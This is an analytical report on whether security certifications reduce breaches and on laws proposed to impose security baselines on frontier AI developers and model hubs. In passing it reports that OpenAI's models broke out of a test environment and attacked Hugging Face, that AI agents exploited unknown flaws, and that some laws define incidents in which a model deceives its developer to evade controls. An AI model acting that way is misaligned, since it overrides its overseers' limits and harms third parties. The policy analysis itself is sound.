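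These controls cost money. Many package registries rely on donated computing and teams of two or three people, according to IT Pro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. In September 2026, GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others signed a pledge to support paid services for companies that use registries heavily, so that individual developers can keep using the registries for free. If a baseline required every hub and registry to scan uploads, preserve signatures and answer reports around the clock, the smaller ones would need similar funding.

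## Whether certified organisations are breached less often

Package registries can impose a control on everyone who publishes through them, but no one can do the same for the computers of a bank, a hospital or an AI laboratory, so baselines for such organisations rely on each one to install the controls and on an assessor to confirm that it has. Several of these baselines have run for a decade or more, which is long enough in principle to show whether certified organisations are breached less often.

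### Cyber Essentials on paper

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, grew out of an investigation by a forerunner of the NCSC into attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, the investigators judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. Certificates last a year. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which an outside body checks. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

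The test against 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities that Woods and Seymour describe comes from a government-funded study at Lancaster University, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). The researchers took the vulnerabilities from the public lists for 2013 and 2014 and judged on paper whether the controls would stop a remote attacker who exploited each one with widely available tools. They concluded that the controls would fully deal with 131, partly deal with 61 and fail against eight. In 59 of the 61 partial cases, a firm would remain exposed until the vendor released a fix. The eight vulnerabilities that the controls failed against were product flaws that no update could repair.

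Such and colleagues also modelled the networks of four real small firms. Across these networks, the controls fully or partly dealt with more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that applied. Supporters of the scheme often quote this figure without the word "partly", although the controls only partly dealt with about a third of the vulnerabilities.

The study compared a network with all five controls to the same network without them, where every attack succeeded. Few real firms are that exposed. One of the four firms in the study, a finance company, already had a firewall. It also had to run several browsers in several versions because its banks required particular ones, a problem that a certificate might not solve. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 119 applied to it.

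The study excluded insiders, attacks that trick staff, attackers who are physically nearby, and other targeted attacks. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), the later journal version, therefore limits its favourable verdict to remote attacks that use commonly available tools. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examines the same five controls using incident fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an incident. This kind of analysis can identify where a control would interrupt an attack, but finding out how often that happens requires counting incidents at real firms.

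### The government's evaluation

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government, did not try to count attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and firms may not want to disclose them. The consultants instead surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. They had considered following firms from before certification until at least a year afterwards, which would have been a stronger design, but chose the comparison group because it was quicker.

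The two groups were recruited differently. Certification bodies forwarded the survey to their own customers, so nobody knows how many received it. For the comparison group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations and about 6% took part.

Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. However, organisations that had never been certified were similarly confident about their own security. Pye Tait Consulting suspect that both groups were overconfident, which would make confidence nearly useless as a measure of protection. Certificate holders also thought they would very likely have installed the controls anyway. If they were right, the certificate changed little, though some said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses.

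One survey question came close to measuring outcomes. Of 315 respondents who used Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risks, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began doing so, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell. On the day the evaluation came out, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, made a much firmer claim. She said in a speech published by the UK government that organisations that require third parties to be certified are known to have fewer incidents involving those parties.

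The NCSC describes a wealth management company whose 2,800 partner firms had about 80% fewer incidents, but it mentions no comparison group. A company is most likely to impose a new security rule after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better even without the rule.

### The figure of 92% fewer insurance claims

Clark's main evidence was that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, which she said proved the scheme's value. Anne W, who runs the NCSC's work on industry assurance, attributes the figure to the provider of the free cyber insurance that comes with certification. She doesn't say how the provider calculated it or whether the calculation adjusted for differences between certified and uncertified organisations.

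An earlier version of the figure is slightly better documented. The NCSC's annual review for 2023 put the reduction at 80%, based on claims in 2022. According to Pye Tait Consulting, the comparison was with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. Differences between policies therefore can't explain the reduction, though differences between the firms still could. The published accounts mention no correction for the selection effect.

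The claim has also become stronger as it has been repeated. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page applies the 92% figure to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", although the data concern certificates. The NCSC gives the same figure under the words "More resilient".

Claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents. A certified firm gets £25,000 of cover at no extra cost, and may forget about it or decide that a small loss isn't worth a claim. Some certified firms have larger policies elsewhere and can't claim on both, according to the *Cyber Liability Insurance* page of IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC. An uncertified firm with the same policy has presumably paid for it, perhaps because it expected to need it.

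Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 firms have an incident each year, whether or not they are certified. If 20% of the affected certified firms claim and 80% of the affected uncertified firms do, the insurer receives six claims per 1,000 certified firms and 24 per 1,000 uncertified ones. Certified firms would then make 75% fewer claims despite having just as many incidents. If they were also more careful to begin with and had half as many incidents, they would make three claims per 1,000 firms, or 87.5% fewer than uncertified firms.

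These numbers are invented, and only large differences in both habits and carefulness could account for the whole 92%. The controls probably cause some of the gap, but nobody outside the insurer can tell how much. The free policy is only for British organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so even a perfect analysis of these claims would reveal little about a frontier laboratory or a large model hub.

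The insurer could produce a better estimate from records it may already have. In the evaluation, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Comparing these firms' claims before and after certification would reduce the selection effect, because they didn't volunteer out of concern for security. Comparing the basic certificate with Cyber Essentials Plus, for firms of similar size and sector, would give some idea of whether independent testing adds anything.

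Critics of the scheme also rely on a weak statistic. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs ten years after the scheme's launch. It also reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations were certified, so few that the scheme could have prevented every attack on them and barely changed the national total. Coverage is much higher among large firms, but still only about 31%.

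### Following the same firms over time

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) could eventually show whether certified organisations are breached less often, because it follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year and records both their controls and their incidents. In 2025 the researchers interviewed 521 businesses and 273 charities, many of which had taken part before.

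Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely than others to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview, probably because the incident prompted them to. A survey of that later year alone would find well-protected organisations with a recent breach, and readers might wrongly conclude that the controls had failed.

The survey also shows how easily organisations could mistake luck for improvement. About a third of those that reported a harmful incident at their first interview reported only a harmless one at their second. Better controls may explain this, but so may chance.

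Between interviews, some organisations began to follow at least one of three recognised standards (a gain rate of 31%) and others stopped (a loss rate of 20%). Researchers measuring the effect of a baseline therefore need to know when each firm had the controls.

Insurers' data on individual controls help show which parts of a baseline matter. In the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed, including Marsh's, hardening and prompt patching had the best results. Two of the five Cyber Essentials controls, secure configuration and security updates, cover much the same measures. This is moderately good evidence that the scheme includes useful controls. It doesn't show whether certification itself makes a difference, because Marsh compared firms by their reported controls and a firm can patch quickly without being certified.

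### Payment cards and the problem of hindsight

Shops, banks and payment processors handle the same card data, so one careless shop can cause losses for many banks. After years of widespread fraud, the industry created a common baseline, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), with 12 main requirements.

Firms have found it hard to keep meeting the standard's requirements. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses firms against the standard, has published compliance rates for organisations checked between their annual assessments. About 55% met every requirement in 2016, about 28% in 2019 and about 43% in 2020. Most of these organisations had previously passed a full assessment, so their certificates were a poor guide to their security a few months later.

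Verizon also investigates breaches and has reported that none of the breached organisations it examined over several years was fully compliant at the time. Defenders of the standard like this finding because it seems to show that compliance prevents breaches. Taken literally, it would mean that compliance protects perfectly, which is hard to believe of any set of security controls.

Hindsight is a more likely explanation. Before a breach, an assessor has limited time and checks only samples of a firm's systems. Afterwards, an investigator knows where the intruder got in and can examine that spot closely. If the intruder used an unpatched server, for example, the firm had broken the rule on patching. When a standard's rules are broad enough, nearly every breached firm will have broken at least one of them, so almost any breached firm can be found non-compliant.

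The length of the standard makes this worse. If a standard has 300 separate checks and a well-run firm has a 99% chance of passing each one on a given day, its chance of passing all 300 is only about 5%. A thorough investigator would therefore find a violation at about 95% of such firms, including those that have never had a breach.

An assessor certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, and intruders began stealing its customers' card data that November. Target's security may have slipped within weeks, the assessor may have missed something, or the requirements may have been inadequate. If the industry reclassifies every breached firm as non-compliant, nobody can learn which explanation is right. A fair test would have assessors examine breached firms and similar unbreached ones equally thoroughly, without knowing which had been breached.

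There is better evidence that some checks were poor. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) cites an independent evaluation of the scanning tools used to verify compliance with PCI DSS. Some tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so firms with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. The evaluators planted the weaknesses themselves, so hindsight could not distort the result.

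### Health records and self-assessment

The US health data rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 show what can happen when a regulator has too few inspectors. The rules apply to more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. In the early years the regulator relied mainly on these organisations' self-assessments and seldom audited anyone except after a complaint or breach. When it began to audit a sample on its own initiative, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

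The US Department of Defense also let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements, but 2019 audits of a sample found that contractors did not apply the controls consistently. Some did not require a second login factor, and some managed vulnerabilities badly. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

These audits are good evidence about conformance because the auditors compared what organisations had claimed with what they had done. The health data are much less useful for judging whether the rules reduce breaches. Breaches rose sharply between 2010 and 2023, while the regulator's investigative staff fell by 30%. Hospitals also moved their records online in those years and attackers grew more numerous, so the rise may not be due to weak enforcement. The rules cover almost the whole industry, so there is no obvious group of similar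 organisations outside them to use as a comparison.

The regulator lists every breach that affects more than 500 people, on a website that critics call the "wall of shame". This gives organisations a reason to avoid breaches, but the list alone can't show whether compliant organisations are breached less often.

Random audits could supply a comparison, because the organisations the regulator picks by chance should on average resemble those it doesn't audit. If the audited organisations later had fewer breaches, the audits would be the most likely reason. The sample would have to be large, since most organisations have no serious breach in a given year, and the regulator has at times had only 60 inspectors. The audits would also have to examine the right things, and in 2024 the health department's inspector general found them too narrow to assess effectively how well organisations protected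 electronic records.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in the rules for payment cards, health, nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, defence contractors and cloud services. They count seven regimes, though their table lists eight. They identify four elements that a regime needs and illustrate what goes wrong when one is weak.

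| Element | What it involves | An example of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, staff and expertise | Approvals of cloud services took so long that some federal agencies used unapproved ones |
| Security requirements | Clear standards for protecting systems and data | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities for over a decade |
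| Verification | Audits, scans, reports or self-assessments | Health organisations assessed themselves and missed basic safeguards |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of contracts or licences, publicity | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, until a law of 2005 allowed penalties |

As with the cloud services, a strict approval process for AI platforms can lead people to avoid it, and they may then use something less secure than what the approver would have accepted quickly.

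The case studies indicate that regimes with all four elements are "effective" in the limited sense of achieving wider compliance. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on the security of the organisations covered to draw firm conclusions about which approach protects them best. They also warn that each regime had its own aims and political circumstances, and do not recommend copying any of them.

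The comparison does help with designing requirements. Detailed rules are easier to understand and audit, according to a security manager who worked under the rules for classified information. Flexible rules suit organisations with different systems, but require each one to assess its own risks, which small healthcare providers struggled to do because they lacked the expertise. A small package registry would probably have the same trouble.

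### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates attest

AI companies hold SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates more often than Cyber Essentials, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI advertised some at the time of the July breach. These documents cover different things.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Who chooses the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | The organisation's answers about five controls | The scheme |
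| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same, with tests of a sample of systems | The scheme |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether the design of the controls was suitable on a given date | The company, within general criteria |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and whether the controls worked over a period of months | The company, within general criteria |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | The company, which must justify leaving out listed controls |
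| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether it has such a system for AI | The company, in a similar way |

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, although companies often call it a certificate. The full report describes the systems the auditor examined, the tests and any failures, and is much more informative than a badge on a website. Companies usually show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

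An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company identifies its security risks, decides how to treat them and reviews the results. It doesn't guarantee any particular control. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to how a company develops or uses AI, including the effects on people. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could still publish a model with a security flaw.

Pye Tait Consulting found signs that an organisation can be certified for managing risks and still lack basic controls. Of 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The group is small, and some may have had good reasons for their choices. Still, a customer who assumed that ISO/IEC 27001 certification included all five controls would often have been wrong.

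In all of these schemes, the company seeking a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who fails many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Cyber Essentials had more than 340 certification bodies in 2024, so an unhappy applicant had plenty of alternatives. Careless assessors can also lose their accreditation or reputation, but only if someone notices, and few customers can check an assessor's work.

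Many assessors also give advice. Cafcass, a public body that represents children in family courts, told Pye Tait Consulting that its assessor had explained what it needed to change and that it had then gone through a mock assessment. This probably made Cafcass safer, but it also means an assessor may judge the results of their own advice. A scheme could keep the benefit of advice and still get an independent check by choosing and paying a different assessor to repeat a random sample of assessments. The health and defence audits did something similar, and found far more problems than the organisations had reported.

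### LiteLLM and the allegations about Delve

LiteLLM had security certifications when attackers compromised it through its build system in March 2026. It had obtained them with the help of Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for certification audits.

That same month an anonymous critic accused Delve of misleading customers into believing they complied with security and privacy standards. Delve denied this, saying that its software organises evidence for auditors and that only independent auditors issue the final reports.

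The accusations are unproven, and the attack on LiteLLM does not confirm them. The attack could have happened even after a careful, honest audit. In a SOC 2 audit, for example, the auditor tests the controls the company has described. If LiteLLM's controls included a yearly supplier review but did not fix the version of every tool in the build system, the company could have passed while remaining open to a harmful update. An auditor who did test the build system might have sampled it months before the attack.

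The timing of the two stories does not establish that bad certificates caused the breach, though it made that easy to assume. An investigator would have to identify a control certified as being in place, show that it was missing, and show that it would have stopped the attackers. The first two steps are needed to show that the certificate was false. If the missing control would not have stopped the attackers, the false certificate would still be a serious matter, but not the cause of the breach.

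If independent auditors are responsible for the reports, as Delve replied, a customer relying on a certificate needs to know who the auditors were, who chose them and what they tested. For a library such as LiteLLM, the most useful detail would be whether the audit covered the build system and the accounts that publish releases, since an attacker who controls either one can reach every user.

### Testing the checklist criticism

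Critics of security certificates often say that they reduce security to a checklist. Mitch and colleagues quote the common complaint that organisations treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing it makes them secure. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Organisations get certified for commercial reasons.
2. They do what the assessor checks and little else.
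3. Assessors do not reliably find out whether the controls work.
4. The controls on the list do little to stop real attacks.

If all four are true, certificates cost money and prevent few breaches.

There is good evidence that organisations seek certification for commercial reasons. Government contracts were the most common main reason for getting certified under Cyber Essentials, and an earlier evaluation also found that most organisations were responding to customers or contracts. Systems patched only to win a contract are still patched, so commercial motives are a problem only if they lead firms to do the minimum.

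The evidence is mixed on whether organisations keep up their security after certification. In the Cyber Essentials survey, 76% of certificate holders said that they had taken further measures. They rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for uncertified organisations, which doesn't suggest that the certificate had made them complacent. These are self-reports, though, and the certified organisations may have cared more about security from the start. But in the payment card figures, many firms that had passed an assessment no longer met every requirement at the next check.

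The criticism of assessors is the best supported. Health organisations and defence contractors overstated their compliance when they assessed themselves, and some payment card scanners missed known weaknesses. Other people found these failures by running better checks, so the failures are a reason to distrust self-attestation and untested scanners, but not all assessment.

The controls themselves probably give firms some protection. The Lancaster researchers found that five basic controls would counter most attacks that use common tools, and the insurers' data support two of the same measures. Neither study measured the effect of a certificate.

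The critics' argument is stronger for advanced, targeted attacks, which Cyber Essentials was not designed to stop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws. A hub or laboratory with only the five Cyber Essentials controls would have stopped many ordinary intruders, but it would have needed stronger internal boundaries to contain those agents.

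## Proposals to make a baseline binding on AI developers

Many British firms got certified under Cyber Essentials because a government contract required it. Governments could also make a security baseline a condition of contracts with AI developers, or they could write one into law and punish companies that ignore it. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that cover security at the largest developers. Congress is considering several stricter proposals.

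### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues compared compliance regimes in other industries for RAND. They also designed three possible regimes for frontier laboratories and a fourth option without a formal regime.

In the strictest of the three models, Congress would create a new institute within the Department of Commerce. A developer would register its model and assess its own security. The institute would assign it to a risk tier, review its security plan and inspect its premises, and government teams would try to break in. In the second model, a developer would need an authorisation to sell to federal agencies, much as cloud companies do under FedRAMP, and the requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the data. In the third, companies would choose whether to join a certification scheme, but its rules would bind them once they joined.

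The fourth option lets each company choose its own protection. Government agencies could help by sharing intelligence about attackers, lending their penetration testers and giving laboratories access to official programmes for vetting staff.

| Model | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Penalty | Security | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
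| Government-enforced standards | New institute, under an act of Congress | Government inspectors and testers | Graduated fines, suspension of operations, publicity | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | White House budget office and the federal procurement agency | Outside assessor | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Consortium with committees | Outside auditor, then a committee | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
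| Self-regulation with public help | Each company | Each company | None, apart from lost business | Low | Low | High |

The last three columns give RAND's own ratings, which are expert judgements informed by the case studies and 17 interviews. No AI developer has yet worked under any of the three regimes. The top rating for government enforcement assumes a regulator with enough staff to enforce the rules, which the American health regulator did not have. Mitch and colleagues argue that strict rules make sense if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter ones may be enough if the danger is more modest. They also think companies might follow an industry scheme more sincerely because they helped to write it.

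### European law

The EU's AI Act is closest to RAND's first model. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirement.

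Under the code, a developer first sets a security goal by naming the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the range of RAND's SL3. The developer then chooses measures to meet the goal, such as protecting unreleased weights and having outsiders review its security. The code exempts a model from these measures if anyone can already download a more capable one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for such models. It can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

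The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products. Since 11 September 2026 it has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Companies must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security. Companies must also inform affected users.

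The act's deadlines are firmer than those in the October 2026 American practices, but they might not have covered the July breach. This is because the act's definition of an exploited flaw refers to a "malicious actor", and lawyers could argue about whether a laboratory's own model is one.

### State law in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The law does not prescribe the controls, so a company could be penalized for falling short of its own strict framework but not for following a weak one. SB 53 therefore falls between RAND's first and fourth models, since the state enforces rules that the company largely wrote.

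The maximum penalty under the Californian law is $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the highest EU fine would be 300 times the Californian maximum.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. As passed, it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if the loss causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The July breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it involved this kind of deception. A hub could not rely on this requirement for early warning of a similar intrusion.

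New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Brundage (2026) notes that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify developers' claims about safety and security, a problem that audits address. However, if a law lets a company decide what its framework contains, an auditor can check whether the company follows the framework but can do little if its commitments are weak.

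Companies have started to adapt to the new rules. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code. Six weeks later, its models were attacking Hugging Face. The framework is good evidence that OpenAI had adopted the rules on paper, but it doesn't indicate whether the company could contain a model during a dangerous test.

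California also sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. The same month, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

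### Voluntary federal commitments

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as focused largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord fits RAND's fourth model. A company that broke it would risk damage to its reputation but not a fine, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the signatories, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

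The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when giving four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than most outsiders see. But ITPro describes their work as examining how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice if the models misbehaved. None of the four has the job of checking whether an intruder could steal OpenAI's weights or whether its test networks are closed.

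Separately, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release so that agencies can measure the models' hacking ability. The administration finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose the results or confirm that a test took place.

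Secrecy would be a serious defect in a shared baseline, because platforms can't follow rules they haven't read or check whether others are following them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise based on export controls, for which the government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger a review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy also doubts that the process is voluntary in practice, since laboratories probably calculate that resisting would be worse for them than cooperating.

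### Proposals for a federal law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal rules. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's first blueprint, published in June, would have the government's AI standards centre evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but would not let it approve or block a release. The blueprint also called for a federal framework, similar to Illinois's SB 315, that would replace state laws on the same risks.

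The second blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, followed on 21 October and draws on the July breach. It calls on governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, companies that run models for others, companies that offer AI products, and users. This is the broadest duty in any of the main proposals, but it is so general that its value for a baseline would depend on which controls a regulator chose.

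Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient each time a model was about to cross a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle how the standards would be enforced. The proposal would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. A security duty that began at such a threshold would therefore be easy to dispute.

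Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

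The power to stop a model would be narrow. The department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause damage above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The government could go to court before such harm occurred, but it would struggle to base a case on a breach like July's, in which the models read five datasets connected with a test.

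*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), circulated on 17 November, would give the government a much larger role. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences. If Congress adopted the framework, it would put almost all of RAND's first model into effect.

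The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. That looks optimistic, given how slowly NIST has produced its AI overlays.

Senators have discussed a less detailed alternative, a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A baseline could matter a great deal even if such a law never mentioned one, because companies would need some standard to show that their steps were reasonable. The draft bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

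That last provision is one of the main points of dispute. In September a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to treat federal rules as a minimum that states could add to. They also asked for mandatory independent audits against government standards. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but a weak one that replaced state law could leave some platforms with fewer duties than they have now.

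Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and members of both parties support mandatory frameworks for frontier developers. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because President Trump could refuse to sign it.

### Which platforms the rules reach

Most of these measures apply to companies that develop large models. The last column of the table is partly inference, because few of the documents mention hubs or registries.

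| Measure | Closest RAND model | Who has the security duty | Position of a hub, registry or evaluation contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Government-enforced | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Covered only if it develops such a model |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Government-enforced | Sellers of software and connected devices | Covered for products it sells, but usually not for hosting other people's |
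| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Between government-enforced and self-regulation | Large frontier developers | Not covered |
| White House accord | Self-regulation | The six signatories | Contractors may serve as auditors |
| OpenAI's October blueprint | Government-enforced | Developers, companies that run or offer models, and users | Covered when it runs or uses models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government-enforced | The largest developers | Evaluators must register and report on developers |
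| November framework | Government-enforced | Developers, according to hazard level | Examiners check developers |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to addressing hubs and registries directly, though mainly to exclude them. Its preamble states that hosting software on an open repository or through a package manager does not by itself amount to putting a product on the market. This protects volunteer registries from duties they lack the resources to meet, but it also means that the act's 24-hour reporting deadline would not generally apply to an intrusion into a registry's own upload system.

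Under OpenAI's blueprint, Hugging Face would have duties for the service that runs models for customers. The blueprint would cover the company's dataset workers, where the July intruder got in, only if a regulator read the word "users" broadly.

The rules treat evaluation contractors almost entirely as inspectors. According to Baker Botts, their duties under Anthropic's bill are to review developers and report dangers. But a contractor can also cause an incident, as Irregular did at four laboratories at once with a faulty test scenario. A law requiring outside testing would give contractors more work, so it should also require them to prove that their test environments are closed.

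Laboratories could pass some duties on through contracts. For example, a laboratory that has to protect its unreleased weights can require the same protection from a contractor that handles them. This works less well for hubs and registries. A laboratory that downloads a free package has little power to set terms for the volunteers who wrote it, and these measures would not require a hub to cancel a stolen token within a fixed time.

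Part of the difficulty is deciding who is covered. California's law combines the computing power used to train a model with the company's revenue, and RAND's first model would also use computing power to set its risk tiers. A hub could fall below any such threshold and still deliver files to millions of machines. Downloads would better measure the damage a hub could do. npm took this approach when it required a second login factor, starting with the maintainers of its most popular packages.

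Some voluntary efforts include hubs. In August, Hugging Face and several laboratories signed an open letter, published by OpenAI, that called for partnerships to raise security standards. Hugging Face also helped draft SAFE. Neither the letter nor SAFE commits Hugging Face to a particular set of controls.

### The debate over mandates

The oldest objection to compulsory rules is that they take a larger share of small organisations' budgets. If an annual audit cost $500,000, it would add 0.05% to the costs of a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research. It would take a quarter of a package registry's $2 million budget, and the registry might have to dismiss the people who answer security reports. Thresholds solve this problem for small developers but create the gap for hubs and registries. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a middle course by giving lighter duties to organisations that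 support open-source projects without selling them, and exempting them from fines.

Large companies can also benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict standards could favour firms with more resources. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that no new measure should create a regulatory apparatus that concentrates power in a few companies. This worry is reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic are proposing their own rules. However, Anthropic's bill would exempt smaller rivals, since the framework it is based on covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A startup would be at a greater disadvantage if customers came to expect the same expensive audits from everyone.

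Attackers can also change their methods faster than legislators can change a law. Even guidance can go years without an update, as it did for American chemical plants. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by stating only the goal in the law and leaving the controls to a document that experts revise, as the EU does with its code.

A standard can be written so that it adjusts to new tools without being revised. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that a jailbreak scores zero for capability if it lets an attacker do nothing that existing tools don't already allow, so the same jailbreak may score lower in 2028 than today. The scale does not set a baseline, but a rule on login security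 could use the same idea by requiring protection against whatever phishing tools are currently on sale, rather than naming a particular kind of login code.

The best argument for a mandate is that competition can discourage laboratories from improving security on their own. Suppose two laboratories compete, and better security would save each of them $100 million a year in expected theft losses but delay its next model. The delay would cost a laboratory $300 million if its rival released on time and $50 million if both were late. Neither would act alone, because it would lose $200 million overall. If a rule bound both, each would gain $50 million, and everyone whom a stolen model might harm would also be safer.

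These figures are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar problem. In its proposal, as InfoCom reports, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company has an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice.

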